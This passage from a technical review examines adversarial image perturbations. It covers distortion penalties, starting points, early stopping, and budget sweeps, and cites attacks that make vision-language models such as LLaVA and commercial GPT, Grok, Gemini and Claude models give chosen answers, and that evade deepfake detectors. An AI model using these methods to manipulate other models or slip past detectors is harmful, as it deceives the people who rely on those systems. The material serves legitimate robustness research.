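With w₃ set to zero, the attack still uses visual sensitivity to choose the patch's position and to update pixels, taking smaller steps where sensitivity is high. The update rule averages the gradient over the three colours and scales each pixel's red, green and blue values by the same factor, so a pixel gets lighter or darker but keeps its base colour. When Adam, a standard optimiser, replaced this rule, success rose from 99.4% to 100%, but LPIPS went from 0.07 to 0.66 and SSIM from 0.97 to 0.13. The update rule therefore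 accounts for most of the low visibility, as the paper acknowledges, and the penalty may add little. The paper does not explain why LPIPS is 0.07 in this comparison but at least 0.108 at every weight in the other comparison.

### Penalties on a network's features

A penalty can also measure change inside a neural network, and this too affects where the perturbation goes. In *Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, Elliott, Law and Russell (2019) added the squared change in several layers of the attacked classifier to an ordinary squared L2 penalty. Deep networks can amplify a tiny pixel change from layer to layer, and the added term penalizes perturbations that depend on this amplification. The term can't cover every layer, because then the classifier's answer would hardly change.

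The resulting perturbations were concentrated on objects and left backgrounds mostly untouched. Elliott and colleagues measured this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by drawing a box around the largest connected area of strong change in each and comparing it with a box around the main object. With one method of setting the threshold for "strong", the boxes failed to match on 46% of photographs, compared with 66% for DeepFool, which minimises L2. Two other methods gave smaller differences between the two attacks. DeepFool also uses a different algorithm, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. A perturbation concentrated on an object is also not necessarily harder to see, as the changes around the cat's eyes in the 2019 viewer study showed.

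Laidlaw and colleagues penalised LPIPS distance instead, in an attack that minimises

margin + λ · max(0, LPIPS − ε)

The penalty is zero until the LPIPS distance reaches ε, then rises in proportion to the excess. The attack adjusts λ to bring the image within the limit, so the penalty enforces a budget. Laidlaw and colleagues also built a projected version, which uses one approximate calculation to choose each step and another to bring the image back to the limit. The penalty version was stronger, reducing the most resistant classifier they tested to 2.4% accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

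When LPIPS is used as a penalty, the optimiser can lower it by finding changes that LPIPS underestimates, even if people would see them. For example, LPIPS scales the numbers at each position in a layer to length 1, so it ignores any change that multiplies them all by the same factor. In a simplified network with no constant offsets, halving the brightness of the whole picture would halve all these numbers, and the LPIPS distance would be zero. Real networks have offsets, so LPIPS would detect some of the difference.

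Ghildyal and Liu computed changes that made LPIPS overestimate differences, whereas penalising an attack by its LPIPS distance favours changes that LPIPS underestimates. A low LPIPS distance is therefore weaker evidence of a faint change when the attack was optimised against LPIPS. In some experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues use one network for the penalty and attack another, but this does not remove the risk, because the optimiser still has the gradients of both.

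## Why starting from the carrier image keeps the result close

The penalties described so far pull the image back toward the carrier after the attack loss has pushed it away. Many attacks produce faint perturbations without a penalty because they start from the carrier image and stop soon after leaving it. The linear example shows how this works, and why a penalty matters much more when an attack starts somewhere else.

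### Distance along the gradient and to the side

In the linear example, the margin is 3 and its gradient has length 4 everywhere, so the decision boundary is 0.75 away along the gradient and farther in any other direction. Gradient descent on the attack loss moves the image only along that gradient. If it starts from the carrier image, the first successful image it reaches is therefore the nearest one in L2. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives the smallest perturbation for a linear classifier as −f(x) · w / ‖w‖², where f is the score and w is its gradient.

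Suppose the attack starts from uniform random noise, and the carrier image is plain mid-grey, 224 × 224 pixels with all 150,528 colour values at 0.5. The squared difference between 0.5 and a random value from 0 to 1 averages 1/12, so the Euclidean distance between the noise and the carrier image is about √(150,528 / 12) = 112.

Only a tiny part of that distance, typically about 0.29 units, lies along the gradient. The rest is at right angles to the gradient, where moving the image changes neither the margin nor the attack loss, so descent never removes it. Descent moves the image less than 2 units along the gradient, which changes the label, and the image ends up about 112 units from the carrier image.

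A squared penalty removes the sideways distance, but only if the attack runs long enough. If the step size times λ is 0.05, each step removes a tenth of the whole displacement, and the sideways distance falls below 1 after 45 steps. With λ = 1, a step size of 0.05 and a hinge loss, the label changes after about five steps, when the image is still at a distance of about 66 from the carrier. An attack that starts from noise must therefore continue past its first success and keep the closest successful image it finds.

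The table gives the final L2 distance in this example, ignoring small overshoots.

| Starting point | No penalty | Squared penalty, stopping at first success | Squared penalty, 100 steps, closest success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier image | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Uniform noise | 112 | about 66 | 0.75 |

The result also depends on the type of step. Sign steps change every value by the same amount, so from the carrier image they lead to the nearest successful image in L∞, not L2. In the five-value example from the previous section, they end at an L2 distance of 0.84.

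### How close the first success is in real networks

In a real network, the gradient changes direction along the way, so the first adversarial image an attack finds may not be the closest one. *DeepFool* (2015) describes an attack that treats the network as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest boundary of that linear model, and repeats until the label changes. The attack has no penalty or budget for distortion, so only the starting point, the choice of steps and the stopping rule keep its images close to the original.

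Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, compared it with attacks that search for the smallest perturbation. The table shows median L2 distances.

| Model | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner | SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks, ImageNet | 1.36 | 1.17 | 0.80 |

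DeepFool's perturbations were 1.7 to 3.4 times as long as the best ones, but still very small. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 picture, a distance of 0.31 changes each value by about a fifth of one level out of 255. On ResNet-50, Carlini and Wagner's penalised attack found perturbations a third shorter than DeepFool's, but it used about 83,000 gradient computations per image, compared with DeepFool's 23. Ordinary gradient descent may do worse than DeepFool, whose steps are calculated to reach the nearest boundary. DeepFool did badly on an MNIST model trained to resist attacks, with a median distance of 5.31, against 1.26 for ALMA, the augmented Lagrangian attack.

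Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found two causes of the extra distance. DeepFool often overshoots, and on a CIFAR-10 network most of its perturbations still worked after being shrunk by nearly a tenth. Its perturbations also often point in the wrong direction. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary is parallel to the gradient there, so the cosine of the angle between them is 1. For DeepFool, the cosine was 0.89 on LeNet, a small early network, but only 0.14 on ResNet-18 and 0.21 on the wide residual network.

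SuperDeepFool corrects the direction by keeping only the part of the perturbation that lies along the current gradient. In the linear example, one such step would remove the entire sideways distance of 112. An attack can therefore correct a poor path without a penalty term if it has another way to discard sideways movement.

Networks seem to have successful images near almost any starting point, not only near photographs. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) measured how far photographs of other things and images of uniform noise are from the region that each of several models labels "truck". The two distances were strongly correlated across models, and the distance from photographs was only slightly shorter. An attack that starts from noise is therefore likely to succeed near the noise, where images don't resemble any particular photograph.

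Descent in real networks also seems to preserve sideways distance. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD many times on the same picture from random starting points within the budget. The final images had similar losses but were about as far apart as random points in the budget, and the angles between them were close to 90°. For a CIFAR-10 picture and a budget of 8/255, two random points are about 1.4 apart in L2, several times the distance a minimum-norm attack needs on an ordinary network.

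### A proof that descent takes a short path

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, prove that gradient descent can end near the solution closest to its starting point, even when the problem is not convex. They study the training of models with more weights than training examples, where many settings of the weights fit the examples perfectly. An attack is similar in that it adjusts many pixel values to control only a few scores.

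The theorem covers the loss ½‖f(θ) − y‖², where θ is the set of numbers being adjusted, f(θ) is the outputs and y is the required outputs. It has three conditions:

1. Near the starting point, the singular values of the Jacobian, the matrix of the outputs' gradients, lie between two positive numbers, α and β. With a single output, α and β are simply lower and upper limits on the length of its gradient.
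2. The Jacobian does not change much in that region. Either the difference between any two points is at most α²/(2β), or the Jacobian changes smoothly, by at most L per unit of distance.
3. The step size is at most 1/(2β²). The smooth version may require even smaller steps.

The first two conditions must hold within a radius of 4‖f(θ₀) − y‖/α around the starting point, θ₀. Descent then reaches a loss of zero, and both the length of its path and its final distance from θ₀ are at most 4β/α times the distance from θ₀ to the nearest solution. A sharper version lowers the factor to β/α but requires smaller steps.

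In the linear example, α and β are both 4, so the sharper limit equals the shortest distance and descent ends at the nearest solution. If the gradient's length varied between 2 and 6, the sharper limit would be three times the shortest distance, and the simpler limit would be 12 times that distance.

DeepFool's cosines roughly indicate whether image classifiers meet these conditions. Under the first version of condition 2, a single output's gradient can change by at most half of α, so it can turn by at most 30°. A perturbation built from such gradients would have a cosine of at least 0.87 with the final gradient. LeNet's 0.89 is consistent with this, but the values for the two larger networks are far too low. The smooth version allows larger turns, so the cosines do not rule it out. The theorem therefore explains how an attack can stay close without a penalty, but does not guarantee that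 an attack on a modern classifier will do so.

### Step limits and early stopping

The number and size of an attack's steps can limit distortion even without a penalty or stated budget. Ten sign steps of 1/255 cannot move any pixel value by more than 10/255, so they impose the same limit as a budget of 10/255. A stated budget can have an effect only if the number of steps multiplied by their size exceeds it. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026), an attack on a system that plans actions from images, uses 100 sign steps, each a tenth of the budget. Together these steps could move a pixel value by ten times the budget, so the budget sets the limit.

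With ordinary gradient steps, the number of steps can have the same effect as λ. In the linear example, the push before the boundary is 4, so k steps of size η move the image 4ηk. A squared penalty makes the image settle at 2/λ. The two distances are equal when

λ = 1 / (2ηk)

Ten steps of 0.01 produce a change of length 0.4, the same as setting λ = 5. Taking twice as many steps is equivalent to halving λ. Stopping at the boundary corresponds to λ = 2.67, the largest weight at which the attack succeeds. The stopping rule therefore finds this result in one run, while Carlini and Wagner's search for the smallest successful constant takes several, at least while the gradient stays the same.

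Statisticians have studied a similar equivalence in model training. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) compares least-squares training stopped at time t with *ridge regression*, which adds a squared L2 penalty, here with weight 1/t. If the training steps are infinitely small, early stopping has at most 1.69 times the estimation error of ridge regression at every t. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) extends the connection to steps of ordinary size and shows that the solution after any number of steps also solves a generalised ridge problem.

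These results usually assume that training starts from zero, but an attack starts from an image. *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2024) covers a setting closer to an attack, a series of regression tasks in which training on each task starts from the solution to the previous one. Early stopping is again equivalent to an L2 penalty. All three papers concern linear regression, so they support the comparison with deep networks only by analogy.

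The equivalent penalty acts on distance from the starting point, which does not have to be the carrier image. An attack that starts from noise and stops early produces an image close to that noise.

### Two attacks without a penalty

A January 2025 post on the Rosmine ML Blog, *Why this AI thinks the xfinity logo is a hate symbol*, gives a practitioner's account of this effect. The writer altered pictures to make LLaVA 7B, an open vision-language model, give a chosen answer. The attack raised the probability of the answer's first token (a word or part of a word), then of the first two together, and so on. It repeatedly converted the picture to whole-number pixel values and stopped as soon as the converted picture produced the full answer.

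The writer had expected to need a term in the loss to keep the picture close to the original, but "surprisingly it just worked" with only small changes, though noise was still visible on close inspection. In an earlier attempt on another model with smaller inputs, the changes were "large and ugly". The writer suggests that larger inputs make the optimisation easier, but did not test this rigorously. The post gives no distortion measurements and does not compare runs with and without a penalty, so it shows only that an attack can succeed without one.

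In *VIP*, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) report measurements for a similar method. Their attack protects privacy by hiding an object in a chosen part of a photograph from a vision-language model. It reduces both the attention that the model's vision encoder gives to that part and the size of the numbers that carry its content. A weight, λᵥ, balances these two goals, but the loss has no penalty on distortion.

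In the main experiments, VIP starts from the carrier image and has no distortion budget. It uses the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001 for up to 1,500 steps, and stops once the model no longer detects the object. Adam typically changes a pixel value by up to about the learning rate at each step, so 1,500 steps could take it across its full range from 0 to 1. The step limit therefore places almost no restriction on how far the image can change, and only the starting point, the loss and the stopping rule keep it close to the carrier.

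LLaVA still detected the object in 1.7% of 1,000 perturbed ImageNet photographs, which had an average SSIM of 0.77 and LPIPS of 0.18. For BLIP-2, another vision-language model, the detection rate was 6.1%, with an average SSIM of 0.89 and LPIPS of 0.10. By SSIM and LPIPS, the BLIP-2 images are about as close to their originals as the RAID images with a budget of 8/255, while the LLaVA images fall between the RAID images at 8/255 and 16/255. The perturbations were more noticeable in flat areas than in textured ones.

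Brachemi Meftah and colleagues also ran VIP with two budgets:

| Budget | BLIP-2: object detected | BLIP-2: SSIM | InstructBLIP: object detected | InstructBLIP: SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20/255 | 30.8% | 0.938 | 39.6% | 0.937 |
| 0.2 (51/255) | 12.2% | 0.804 | 7.9% | 0.638 |
| None | 6.1% | 0.893 | 10.5% | 0.864 |

The images were closer to the originals with no budget than with a budget of 51/255. An attack without a budget can use every image that the budget allows, so the budget itself cannot have forced this difference. The optimiser must have taken a different path or stopped at a different point. The smaller budget improved SSIM, but the model detected the object several times as often.

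Like the blog post, *VIP* suggests that larger inputs make fainter perturbations possible. LLaVA's encoder takes 336 × 336 pixels and the other two models' encoders take 224 × 224, so an attacker has 2.25 times as many values to change on LLaVA. When the attack used only the first layer of the encoder, SSIM was 0.77 on LLaVA, 0.49 on BLIP-2 and 0.54 on InstructBLIP, which fits the suggestion. But when the attack used 24 layers, SSIM on the two models with smaller inputs rose to 0.89 and 0.86, higher than LLaVA's. The choice of attack loss therefore mattered at least as much as input size, and the models also differ in other ways.

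No published experiment appears to vary the starting point and the penalty separately while keeping the model, loss and stopping rule the same. The patch attack in *IAP* covers part of the comparison, because its patch starts as the carrier image's own pixels. The visibility penalty made almost no difference to LPIPS, as expected from the linear example when an attack starts from the carrier image, but the attack's update rule may be the main reason for this result.

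### When the result drifts away

Starting from the carrier image does not limit how far an attack eventually goes. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so a long run keeps adding distortion. In the linear example, with a step size of 0.01 and no penalty, an attack using this loss changes the label after 25 steps, when the distortion has a length of 0.76. The length grows to 2.0 after 1,000 steps and 2.6 after 10,000. If the attacker minimises the margin itself, every step is the same size, and the length would reach 40 after 1,000 steps.

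*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) examines the same problem in model training. When no finite set of weights minimises the logistic loss, adding an L2 penalty still gives a single, finite solution. The paper connects the path of gradient descent over time with the path of penalised solutions as the penalty weakens. A long run therefore resembles an attack with a very small λ.

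More difficult targets also increase distortion, even when the attack stops at its first success. If the margin in the linear example were 12 instead of 3, the nearest success would be 3.0 away. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) report in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* that an earlier attack made LLaVA, a vision-language model, output a fixed string 94% of the time with a budget of 4/255. Their own attack had the harder goal of making the more recent Qwen3-VL name an object from a second picture as the main object, confirm that this object was present and deny that the original object was there. It met all three conditions for 38.2% of image pairs at 4/255 and 72% at 16/255. Both attacks used hard budgets, so the results show that successful images exist close to the original, but not that an attack without a budget would find them.

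Large steps can carry the image well past the boundary before the attack checks for success. In the linear example, a single step of size 0.5 moves the image by 2.0, when 0.75 would have been enough. Small steps reduce the overshoot but take longer.

The attack loss can also directly cause a large visible change. In one test on LLaVA, VIP reduced only the size of the numbers carrying the object's content, not attention. The optimiser then blurred the object, and SSIM fell to 0.67. The model still detected the object in 58.3% of the pictures, so the attack damaged the image much more and succeeded far less often than when it reduced both.

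### Starting a short distance away

Starting from a random point near the carrier image sometimes works better than starting at the image itself. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises researchers to try random offsets at least once, because these can reduce the distortion an attack needs by 10%, and adds that at least ten random starting points have worked well. According to *Batch-in-Batch* (2024), researchers first introduced random starts to make attacks less likely to be misled by a complicated loss surface near the image.

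A random start does little harm to an attack with an L∞ budget, because the final image can use the whole budget anyway, but it can be a serious disadvantage for a minimum-norm attack. On a 224 × 224 image, uniform noise of up to 8/255 adds an L2 distance of about 7.0 before the first step, more than 20 times DeepFool's median distance on ResNet-50.

Minimum-norm attacks therefore tend to start at or near the carrier image. The attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) starts at the carrier image by default. When it restarts from a random point, that point is half as far from the carrier image as the best adversarial image found so far. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, 2021) presents FMN, which does not need a starting image that already fools the model. According to *HO-FMN* (2024), FMN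 starts from the unperturbed carrier image and initially sets no limit on distortion.

Some attacks cannot start at the carrier image because their loss has zero gradient there. The untargeted attack in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* maximises the squared distance between the encoder's outputs for the adversarial and original images. When the two images are identical, that distance and its gradient are both zero, so the attack first adds random noise with a standard deviation of one millionth, which is enough to give the optimiser a direction. On a 224 × 224 picture, this noise would add an L2 distance of only about 0.0004. The targeted attack in the same paper aims for a different picture's output, so it has a useful gradient from the beginning and starts at the carrier image.

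### Learned starting points

An attack can also start from a perturbation that already contains information about the target. In *Revisiting CroPA*, Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) criticise random starts for lacking this information. They use an image generator to make a picture of the desired content. Then, before the attack itself, they optimise the starting perturbation so that the vision encoder gives similar outputs for the perturbed image and the generated picture.

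Shahgir and colleagues avoid this problem with SPARK, a small network trained on 50,400 image pairs. SPARK takes an original picture and a target picture and makes a starting perturbation in four passes. An existing attack then refines that perturbation. The table shows average success rates on six open vision-language models, with a budget of 16/255 and 300 optimisation steps.

| Attack | Random start | SPARK start |
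|---|---|---|
| PRAFAttack | 61.6% | 69.0% |
| MPCAttack | 48.5% | 59.9% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 50.5% | 65.8% |

From a SPARK start, PRAFAttack reached a 63.4% success rate after 50 steps, more than it achieved in 300 steps from a random start. After 600 steps, its success rate was still higher from the SPARK start, at 70.2% compared with 66.8%, so the starting point affected which solution the optimiser found as well as how quickly it found one. On picture categories absent from SPARK's training data, PRAFAttack's success rate still rose from 58.8% to 66.6%.

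A learned start has to suit the budget. Perturbations trained for 16/255 and then scaled down or clipped to 8/255 succeeded at most 5.3% of the time on their own, compared with 22.1% for those trained at 8/255. Even with a version of SPARK trained for 8/255, the success rate at that budget rose only from 22.5% to 25.4%. These experiments compare learned starts with random ones, not with the unaltered carrier image. Both kinds of start had the same budget, so the gain is in attack strength rather than closeness.

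### Starting far away and walking back

An attacker who can see only the model's chosen label has no gradient to follow from the carrier image. Random directions are a poor substitute because their expected alignment with the useful direction is zero, as *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) shows. In the linear example with 150,528 values, random noise would need a length of about 291 for its typical effect on the margin to reach 3. The largest possible change to a mid-grey picture, which turns every value black or white, has a length of only 194.

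The Boundary Attack therefore works in reverse, starting from a real picture that the model already gives the desired label and moving towards the carrier image while keeping that label. At each step it tries random sideways moves along the boundary to find one that lets it get closer. The starting distance can be large. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, starting points based on a random picture from another class were at an L2 distance of about 55 from the original.

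*Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) shows how slowly an attack can approach the original photograph when it starts from a different picture. In one example, the original was a salamander and the attack started from the closest butterfly picture, both 64 × 64 pixels. After 1,000 queries to the model, the standard Boundary Attack's image was still at an L2 distance of 9.4 from the salamander, and the butterfly was clearly visible. Using smoother random patterns reduced the distance to 7.5, and adding gradients from a surrogate model reduced it to 4.4, which made the butterfly almost invisible. Over the whole test set, the two changes together reduced the median distance by 53%. The original attack typically needs hundreds of thousands of queries to match the best white-box attacks.

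*Copy and Paste* (2019) recommends starting from an image that is already close to the original and differs from it only in small regions. The attack then has less distance to remove, and it can ignore all the other pixels, so it has fewer directions to search.

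## How much attack success a less visible change costs

A good starting point lets an attack succeed with less distortion, but cutting the budget of any given attack still tends to cost it successes. Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization*, report a plain example. They altered computer-generated pictures so that deepfake detectors would label them real. They computed each perturbation on a detector based on ResNet-50 and tried it on one based on DenseNet-121, another standard network. A conventional attack gave these results at three L∞ budgets:

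| Budget | Attack success rate | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 5.2% | 0.86 |
| 8/255 | 15.4% | 0.79 |
| 16/255 | 43.4% | 0.60 |

Halving the budget from 16/255 to 8/255 removed 65% of the successes, and halving it again to 4/255 removed 66% of the rest. PRAFAttack lost a similar share, 63%, on vision-language models when its budget was cut from 16/255 to 8/255.

These figures describe one attack and don't establish a limit for all attacks on these detectors. Pei and colleagues' own method changes the compressed representation inside an image generator instead of the pixels. It succeeded every time with an SSIM of 0.78, about the same SSIM as the conventional attack at 8/255. They describe the conventional attack only as "traditional", so it is unclear how strong a baseline it was.

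### Why transfer attacks lose more

In the linear example, the decision boundary is an L2 distance of 0.75 away along the model's gradient. On a 224 × 224 picture, a budget of 4/255 already allows an L2 distance of up to 6.1. A white-box attack follows the model's own gradient, so reducing the budget from 16/255 to 4/255 doesn't lower its success rate.

A transfer attack follows the surrogate's gradient instead. Suppose the cosine of the angle between the two gradients is 0.05. Only a twentieth of the movement lowers the target's margin, so the attack must move the image a distance of 15. A budget of 8/255 allows at most 12.2, so the attack fails, while 16/255 allows up to 24.3, so it can succeed. Because margins and angles vary between images, the success rate rises gradually with the budget rather than all at once.

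Reducing visual change also weakens white-box attacks on undefended models, but the effect appears at budgets smaller than most papers test. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier lowered its accuracy from 95.1% to 57.9% at 1/255, 8.9% at 2/255 and 0.1% at 4/255. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) tested CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text, on 14 datasets. AutoAttack at 2/255 reduced its accuracy to 0.08% or less on every dataset. In *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026), an attack on models that infer where a picture came from succeeded on 45 of 50 pictures at 2/255, with a PSNR of around 44 dB.

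Some transfer attacks also lose almost no success at smaller budgets. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tested attacks on medical imaging models at budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. Transfer success stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% on convolutional networks and between 91.4% and 92.8% on vision transformers. The paper concludes that success and perturbation size are largely separate, but this may hold only within the tested range. An attack with a budget of zero can produce no new errors, so success probably rises most steeply below 2/255. Success would also stay flat if the attacks did not use the larger budgets.

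### Models trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training moves the steep part of the curve to larger budgets. The next table uses three CIFAR-10 classifiers with the same architecture from *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*. Each success rate is 1 minus the ratio of accuracy under attack to accuracy on unaltered pictures.

| Test budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training at 1/255 | Adversarial training at 8/255 |
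|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 39.2% | 6.8% | 4.5% |
| 2/255 | 90.6% | 17.5% | 9.8% |
| 4/255 | 99.9% | 45.2% | 21.8% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 78.0% | 48.7% |

Against the most resistant model, halving the budget from 8/255 to 4/255 removes more than half of the successes, even though the attacker has the model's weights. Between 4/255 and 8/255, each extra 1/255 lowered the model's accuracy by a nearly constant 5.6 to 5.8 percentage points. So there is no point, like the one near 3/255 on the ordinary model, beyond which more distortion gains the attacker almost nothing.

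Results on larger photographs are similar. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that ImageNet models trained to resist attacks keep between 26% and 64% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The accuracy of one of the stronger models, a Swin-L transformer, falls from 78.8% to 62.1%, so the attack succeeds on only about a fifth of the pictures the model originally got right. CLIP gains less from such training. At 2/255, two earlier fine-tuning methods in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* averaged about 17% accuracy over the 14 datasets, and the paper's own method did better.

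Attack success at a given budget also depends on the choice of attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that one wide ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 48.4% at 4/255 under 100 steps of PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack. A weak attack can therefore make a small budget look less effective than it is.

### Vision-language models

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* has the most recent budget sweep and tests targeted transfer attacks on five commercial models. The table compares M-Attack with its successor, M-Attack-V2.

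| Model | M-Attack, 4/255 | M-Attack, 8/255 | M-Attack, 16/255 | V2, 4/255 | V2, 8/255 | V2, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4% | 23% | 40% | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8% | 18% | 40% | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6% | 12% | 24% | 19% | 49% | 58% |
| Grok 4.7 | 24% | 75% | 95% | 57% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9% | 47% | 88% | 20% | 69% | 94% |

The effect of tightening the limit on pixel changes varies widely between models. Going from 16/255 to 8/255 lowers M-Attack-V2's success rate by only 2 points on Grok 4.7 but by 24 on GPT-6 Astra. On Grok 4.7, success drops steeply only below 8/255, much as it does in a white-box attack.

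Small differences in the table mean little, because the main experiments use only 100 pairs of pictures and the models' answers vary. Elsewhere in the paper, M-Attack-V2 succeeds 76% of the time on GPT-6 Luna at 16/255, compared with 58% in the table.

In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) found that success rose even more steeply with the perturbation budget on three slightly older commercial models. Averaged over GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, their attack succeeded 4.0% of the time at 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255. More computation cannot easily make up for a smaller budget, since going from 300 steps to 500 at 16/255 added only 2.3 percentage points.

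The definition of success affects these figures as much as the budget does. Yuan and colleagues use the conventional threshold of 0.5 for the judging model's similarity score. At a budget of 16/255, the success rate on Claude Opus 4.6 is 94.2% with a threshold of 0.3 and 12.1% with a threshold of 0.9.

On some models, allowing more distortion does not raise an attack's success rate. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, a targeted attack succeeded only about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision at every distortion budget tested, but more than 45% of the time on Granite-Vision at the larger budgets.

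*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) also found almost no targeted success at 4/255 and chose 8/255 as a compromise. The paper suggests that strong transfer inherently needs larger patterns, but that extra regularisation and a better choice of target picture could probably reduce them. At 8/255, the patterns were much more visible in some pictures than in others.

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an average LPIPS of 0.067 for its perturbations at that budget of 8/255. By comparison, cropping two pixels from a picture and resizing it gave 0.074, and saving it again as a high-quality JPEG gave 0.006. Some of the perturbations were still visible on close inspection.

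### A penalty inside a fixed budget

All these sweeps make a perturbation fainter by lowering the limit on every pixel value. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, keep the limit at 16/255 and add a penalty on the largest change:

minimise L(x + δ) + λ‖δ‖∞ subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/255

Their reasoning is that strong attacks push many values all the way to the limit, which leaves coloured speckle and rings around edges. A plain L∞ penalty would act on only one value at a time, the problem that Carlini and Wagner ran into. Dai and colleagues avoid it by giving every pixel value its own pull, vᵢ. They use the fact that λ‖δ‖∞ equals the largest possible sum of vᵢδᵢ when the sizes of the pulls add up to at most λ. Starting from the carrier image with every pull at zero, each iteration has three parts:

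1. Take the direction that the original attack would use, subtract the pulls, make the step and project the result back within the budget.
2. Increase each pull in proportion to the change in its pixel value, with a correction for how far the value has just moved.
3. If the sizes of the pulls add up to more than λ, project them back to that limit.

The penalty's effect therefore builds up on a value that stays far from the original, and it can act on many values at once. The method, called ST, needs no extra network and can be added to existing attacks.

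Dai and colleagues added the penalty to seven attacks, using 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures, ten steps per attack and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The attacks differ mainly in how they choose a direction. MI-FGSM combines gradients from successive steps, DIM randomly transforms the picture before computing gradients, and OPS and MEF sample points around the current image. The success rate is an average over the surrogate and seven other classifiers. In each cell, the first figure is without the penalty and the second is with it.

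| Base attack | Success rate | LPIPS | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.0% → 32.3% | 0.155 → 0.128 | 28.6 → 30.6 |
| MI-FGSM | 42.9% → 44.2% | 0.289 → 0.198 | 26.9 → 29.5 |
| MDCSMI | 46.7% → 46.9% | 0.343 → 0.317 | 25.6 → 26.3 |
| DIM | 57.1% → 57.2% | 0.296 → 0.220 | 26.9 → 29.1 |
| GRA | 74.7% → 75.2% | 0.262 → 0.213 | 26.6 → 27.8 |
| MDCSMEF | 81.2% → 83.0% | 0.214 → 0.199 | 28.1 → 28.6 |
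| OPS | 96.1% → 95.7% | 0.293 → 0.257 | 26.2 → 27.0 |

Success rose slightly for six attacks and fell by 0.4 points for OPS. LPIPS fell by 17% on average. Dai and colleagues also report DISTS, FID and five other measures. Of these, only FID got worse, and only for PGD. For MI-FGSM, the rise in PSNR corresponds to a drop in the typical change from about 11.5 to 8.6 levels out of 255.

The penalty rarely reduced the largest change, which is what it penalises. In most runs, that change was still at the limit of 16/255, with or without the penalty. Dai and colleagues suggest that the penalty instead reduced the number of values at the limit, which fits the higher PSNR.

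The linear example suggests that the path of the optimisation may matter more than the penalised objective itself. In the version with five pixel values, with the margin itself as the attack loss, moving every value further lowers the total for any λ below 8, so the exact solution uses the whole budget, just as it would without a penalty. Above 8, the exact solution is the unchanged carrier image. No weight gives a result in between, so the intermediate results on real networks must come from the networks' curvature or from stopping after ten steps. The paper's convergence proof does not settle the matter, because it assumes a convex loss and the default step sizes for all seven attacks narrowly miss its conditions.

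### How large the weight can be

Dai and colleagues varied the penalty weight in MI-FGSM from 0.1 to 5.0, where the weight is λ divided by the number of pixel values. Between about 0.5 and 3.0, the perturbation became less visible by their measure, and the success rate held steady or rose slightly. At larger weights, both the size of the perturbation and the success rate fell sharply, as expected from the linear example. The results were better than those of plain MI-FGSM with smaller budgets, so the penalty did more than mimic a smaller budget.

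It is less clear why a moderate penalty would raise success at all. It may remove details that work only on the surrogate. Yuan and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they filtered fine detail out of the gradient at each step. Average success on six vision-language models rose from 62.8% without the filter to 69.0% at a moderate strength, then fell to 53.5% at twice that strength. But a weaker filter gave 60.5%, less than with no filter, so the pattern is noisy.

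Dai and colleagues also replaced the L∞ penalty on MI-FGSM with an L2 or L1 penalty. NIQE in the table measures how natural a picture looks without comparing it to a reference image, and lower values mean it looks more natural.

| Measure | No penalty | L∞ penalty | L2 penalty | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 42.86% | 44.19% | 44.58% | 42.44% |
| PSNR (dB) | 26.92 | 29.48 | 28.35 | 28.70 |
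| LPIPS | 0.289 | 0.198 | 0.258 | 0.241 |
| NIQE | 13.08 | 10.36 | 9.52 | 7.68 |
| FID | 59.85 | 57.65 | 68.62 | 64.50 |

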